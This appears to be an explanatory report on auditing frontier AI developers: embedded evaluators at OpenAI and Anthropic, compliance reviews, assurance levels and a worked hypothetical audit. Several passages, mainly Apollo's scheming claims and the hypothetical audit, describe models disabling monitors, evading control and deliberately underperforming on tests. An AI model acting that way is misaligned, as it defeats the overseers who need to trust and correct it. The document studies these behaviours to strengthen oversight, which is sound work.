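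METR's task is closer to what Apollo's argument supports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. METR may sample versions of the model from different points in training and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI would still choose the run, but this reduces the evaluators' freedom less than usual because others can check whether the run is the largest.

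Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, so it should have white-box access. OpenAI says the findings will mainly be for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but helping a company improve its training is different from telling the public whether the training is safe.

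### Did OpenAI keep its chief executive's promise?

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they do not meet this pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

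Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the programme differently, saying that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which promises an external auditor or evaluator but does not set the level of access.

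The critics are right about the current terms. Transluce, which has signed one of the agreements and has no obvious reason to belittle it, states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The current terms don't show whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details.

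### Employees as evidence

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment. Von Arx says interviews can serve the same purpose, because employees can tell an assessor what the assessor has failed to ask. A list of approved contacts makes this less likely. If an employee not on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Assessors may ask to speak to other employees, but someone with a serious concern would have to raise it with the employer's knowledge. METR's private contact with Anthropic staff in 2025 offered more protection, though it produced only one interview.

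Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish if it found one. If it found no usable records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim formally. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

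Part of this rule is reasonable, because auditors should check testimony against records anyway. But the rule is strictest where records are missing, which is also where testimony is most valuable.

### Access that depends on consent

These assessments have produced results. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its report, outsiders found new weaknesses in the monitoring at two companies, and the investigators at OpenAI reconstructed most of a very complicated incident. All of these companies chose to cooperate. The reports contain little evidence about developers that never invited outside assessors in, and a company under greater commercial pressure, or with worse news to hide, could offer narrower terms or refuse an assessment.

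*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The staffing problem may become less serious, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The money does not address METR's lack of authority, because Anthropic could still end its access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

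Companies have a legitimate worry about giving evaluators deep access, because it makes the evaluators a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information. Working on site with company equipment reduces this risk but lets the company control what the evaluators can use.

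Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A regulator could use both, and could have the outside auditors repeat any tests that can be run without confidential information. Until a law gives evaluators a right of entry, the most useful safeguard is a public record of refusals. Transluce has secured such a record in its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce's six weeks should end in January 2027, and its report is to list what it asked to see, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

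## Designs for auditing a published safety commitment

Standard audit designs would make it harder for developers to negotiate easy audits and would let readers compare results between companies. One proposal is to check whether a company keeps its own promises. Another is to grade how much confidence an audit deserves, and a third is to test whether a company's safety claims are true.

### Compliance reviews

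In a third-party compliance review, an outsider assesses whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework would keep the risks under control. They prefer "review" to "audit" because an audit usually concerns legal duties and gives more assurance. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews.

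A company planning a review has to answer six questions, and Homewood and colleagues suggest three answers to each. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the subject |
| What information do they use? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
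| How do they assess compliance? | Grade the framework's clauses as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a full list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders also get a private summary | A summary; key stakeholders also get detailed results |
| What does a bad result delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in key areas |
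| When does it happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it carries out its policies. Operational information comes from watching and questioning staff at work, and technical information comes from the models and the systems around them.

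Grading the clauses as written takes little effort but leaves a lot to the reviewer's interpretation. The alternative is to break each commitment down into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that change a risk. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. If a company commits to keeping a model's safety case accurate after launch, the controls might include two named employees who monitor it, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

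Homewood and colleagues also describe a scale that rates a process from 1 to 5. A company that promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds would be at level 1 if it made few or no forecasts. At level 3, the usual target, staff follow a written procedure consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. Rating a process this way can reveal that a company has a written procedure but doesn't follow it, though creating such a scale takes a lot of resources.

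Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist review. An accounting firm could read the board minutes and grade vague clauses as it saw fit, and the company would announce only that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural documents alone give limited assurance. A reluctant company might still be willing to start with this version.

Staff are an important source of information at the higher levels. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, or because proof that the company knew about a danger could make it legally liable. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would help.

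The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, sees a more modest role for outsiders, whose assessments can complement and support the work of a company's own teams. One use is confirmation, in which the assessor examines how the company ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, as in Transluce's pilot at OpenAI. The Forum adds that outside assessments are not the only way to build confidence in a safety claim. Internal teams can test a model every day while they build it, which few outsiders can do. But a company that writes both the framework and the tests also decides which claims an outside assessor can confirm.

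Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that part of the law (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

### Four levels of assurance

If a company reports only that it "complied", readers can't tell how thoroughly the reviewer checked. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors always state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) their audit provides. The idea comes from fields such as accounting, where "limited" assurance means less confidence than "reasonable" assurance.

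| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system, with the option to turn its filters off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
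| AAL-2, moderate (months) | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this launch |
| AAL-3, high (years) | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process or decision the auditor asks about | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
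| AAL-4, very high (continuous) | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs everywhere, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit in some other fields. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

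An assurance level applies only while its assumptions hold. A company can make an unchanged model more dangerous by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse when one of them fails.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

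AAL-3 depends on "compute accounting", which tracks all of a company's computing power so that a secret training run would leave an unexplained gap. This is technically difficult, and the cryptographic proofs of training that could support it are still too slow for very large models. AAL-3 also needs accredited auditors who stay for years, funding from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that can read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself.

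At AAL-4, the auditor has to consider that a rich and determined company may be trying to cheat, and may even have tampered with the chips. Auditors would take some chips apart to check, and several independent teams would verify the same facts. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

An arrangement can combine features of different levels. METR's long-term, employee-like access at Anthropic resembles AAL-3, but METR does not have the authority to examine whatever it likes.

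### Testing a developer's safety claims

A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still be wrong about how safe its models are. In September 2026, Apollo Research proposed that embedded evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Its method concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly undermines its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

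Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. "Subversion" here means a model undermining the measures that align or control it or its successors. The second and third columns show how an evaluator might test each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | A finding that would refute it |
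|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, rewards and versions of the model saved along the way | A task in which the model earned more by disabling a monitor |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The tests, and attempts by experts to provoke it | A realistic test in which the model evades control |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of the work it did for staff | One confirmed attempt |
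| Someone would detect reasoning about subversion | The monitoring system, tried out on planted examples | Planted examples that the system repeatedly misses |

For the first claim, Apollo Research recommends a "training-run assessment". Evaluators would examine the later stages of training, including how the developer responded to warning signs.

The third claim is much easier to refute than to prove, because one clear attempt refutes it, while a sample with none still leaves room for doubt. Suppose evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen logs out of a million and find no attempt. By the 3/n rule, they can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 of the million contain one. If they would recognise only half of all attempts, the limit rises to about 600, so the third claim depends heavily on the fourth.

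Evaluators will sometimes be unable to verify or refute a claim. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research said that OpenAI narrowed their four-month pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer. An inconclusive finding is useful if the evaluators can explain why they could not determine the answer, and Apollo made the right to explain this an essential part of the agreement.

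The main weakness of auditing a company against principles it picked for itself is that it can pick easy ones. Apollo avoided this by writing the four claims itself. But the claims cover only one kind of danger, so a model that satisfied all four could still help a criminal make a weapon. The OpenAI pilot has not yet produced results, so it is too early to say how well the method works.

Claims about a model also go out of date when the developer trains the next one. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would grant any access the evaluators request or explain any refusal. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would publish a plan for acting on the evaluators' recommendations.

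### One clause at two assurance levels

Outsiders cannot check from the public record whether Amazon keeps its commitment that testers "will report to Amazon senior leadership" any result above a threshold. Suppose an auditor checks whether Amazon kept it from January to June 2026. The numbers and findings below are hypothetical.

The auditor first saves the version of the framework in force during those months and turns the clause into an audit criterion. The quoted words set no deadline, so testers could send a report a year late and still satisfy them. The auditor asks for any internal guidance written before 2026 and settles on this criterion: "For every result above a threshold, a named member of senior leadership received a written report before the company decided to launch the model or use it more widely inside the company." The audit report should state that the deadline is partly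 the auditor's interpretation, and whether any report arrived late or never arrived.

The auditor needs outside-the-box access to obtain the evidence, which consists of the test results, the reports to leadership and the dates of the decisions. To check that the test results are right, the auditor also needs to query the models, including versions without their usual filters.

It is better for an auditor to start with the results than with the reports, because an auditor who starts with the reports could match each one to a result and still miss results that nobody reported. If the records contain 200 results and three are above the threshold, the auditor looks for the three reports, compares their dates with the dates of the decisions and asks the recipients when they read them.

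The other 197 results might include some that testers scored too low. The auditor reruns the tests for 30 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the results should have been above the threshold, the sample would include at least one of those 20 about 97% of the time. If only one result should have been above it, the chance of including it would be 15%.

Testers may also have left a result out of the records. An unrecorded test would still have used computing power, so the auditor compares the list of tests with records of computer use and privately asks testers whether they remember any others.

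The auditor could reach four different findings:

- Amazon kept the commitment.
- Amazon broke it, for example because one report reached senior leadership nine days after the launch.
- No result crossed a threshold, so the duty to report never arose.
- The auditor could not tell, because records were missing or the company refused access.

The third finding can sound more reassuring than it is, because the tests may have been too weak or a model may have been deliberately underperforming. An auditor with enough access would investigate both possibilities.

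If all goes well, the conclusion could read as follows at the two lower levels:

| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Four weeks on model A; read the results and the report that Amazon supplied; ran some tests of its own | Five months on all the models tested; carried out all the checks above |
| Conclusion | "Senior leadership received a report on the one result above the threshold that Amazon disclosed to us for model A. We relied on Amazon's statement that there were no others. We did not assess other models." | "We traced all three recorded results above the threshold to reports that senior leadership received before the relevant decisions. We reran 30 of the other 197 tests, and none crossed the threshold. We found no sign of unrecorded tests. We assume that our samples were representative and that Amazon did not deliberately conceal results." |

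The assurance level matters most when an auditor reports that nothing was wrong, and less when the auditor reports a breach. For example, if the auditor holds an email dated nine days after the launch and the recipient confirms that it was the first report, the breach is about as certain at AAL-1 as at AAL-2.

Much of this procedure comes from ethics-based auditing. The auditor takes a published commitment as given, turns it into a testable criterion, and compares documents with interviews. The search for missing records resembles the internal auditing that Raji and colleagues describe.

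Other steps are new or much more important for frontier developers. The auditor reruns the company's tests on models that may conceal their abilities, uses records of computing power to look for hidden tests, covers models that no customer has seen, and states a level of assurance for the conclusion. The consequences of an audit can also differ. Mökander and colleagues let managers decide how to respond, whereas a failed review delays certain actions under the two stronger options of Homewood and colleagues.

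### Who pays, and who is qualified

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues expect this pressure to be strongest on small firms, which may get much of their income from one large developer. They point out that companies usually want an auditor with a good reputation, which gives auditors a reason to protect theirs. But a bad audit harms that reputation only if people find out about it, and they may never find out if the evidence is confidential.

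Under the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), evaluators would have no other significant business with the developer, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. They would also have protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed the document, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and stand to gain from more such work, though the conditions would bind them too.

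The condition on continued funding is the most important. An auditor on a fixed fee can still hope for next year's contract, so banning payment for good results doesn't remove the pressure to report them. METR avoids this pressure by taking no payment from the companies it assesses. Brundage and colleagues would require outside funding only from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-2, they would rely on auditors having several sources of income and on waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

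Some assessors have adopted their own rules. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, does not let developers redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. These rules are sensible, but clients and readers have to trust each organisation to enforce its own.

There are also too few qualified auditors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments, and the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Homewood and colleagues compared several types of reviewer and found that Big Four firms know a lot about compliance but little about frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo know a lot about frontier AI but little about compliance. A joint team could cover both, but its members might blame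 each other for mistakes, so Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit.

Because of the shortage, companies are tempted to hire whoever is available. In *Schellman CEO*, a November opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) complains that the White House accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would profit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. The deadline for hiring auditors is only weeks away.

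Accreditation would address part of this problem. An accrediting body checks that an auditor has the skills and independence for a certain type of work, and can withdraw its approval if the auditor falls short. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several grades and separate endorsements for specialist fields. An auditor might be approved to test a model's hacking abilities but not its biological ones. But overly strict requirements could shut out capable newcomers when the field needs to grow.

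A qualified auditor can still do poor work, so Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. New York's experience supports the idea, since the State Comptroller's staff found many potential problems in hiring audits that the responsible agency had missed.

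### Leaks, box-ticking and weak promises

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties, not only auditors, at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest giving each reviewer only the files needed for the task, logging which files reviewers open, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues argue that working at the developer's offices carries less risk of leaks than remote access, although evaluators there may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Secure enclaves can protect some technical tests. Some risk remains even with these measures, but the evidence supports limiting how auditors see sensitive material more than it supports keeping auditors out.

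Another objection is that audits turn into box-ticking. A company could satisfy the control "review possible threats every quarter" with a ten-minute meeting. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors change the scope when they find something unexpected. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue for embedded evaluators, who can follow up a surprise without negotiating new access. But giving auditors more freedom makes companies harder to compare. A sensible compromise would be for auditors to check the same basic controls at every company and reserve part of their time for whatever they find suspicious.

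The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can lend credibility to a weak commitment. Charnock and colleagues quote three developers' frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Under either wording, a company could hire no outside evaluator and still argue that it had complied. In an early paper, UK AISI considered the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, and a compliance review provides even less assurance of safety.

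Audits might also make commitments worse. If only precise promises can lead to embarrassing findings, companies have a reason to write vague ones.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers point out clauses that need a clearer definition, and that companies replace optional wording with "if-then" commitments, which state what will trigger an action. Brundage and colleagues would also measure developers against regulation and industry best practice, so that a weak framework would not be the only standard. Auditors could also publish the number of untestable clauses next to the result. "The company kept nine of its ten testable commitments, and another 15 were too vague to test" would give readers a much better idea of the framework than "90% compliant", and the company would gain nothing by making the tenth commitment vague.
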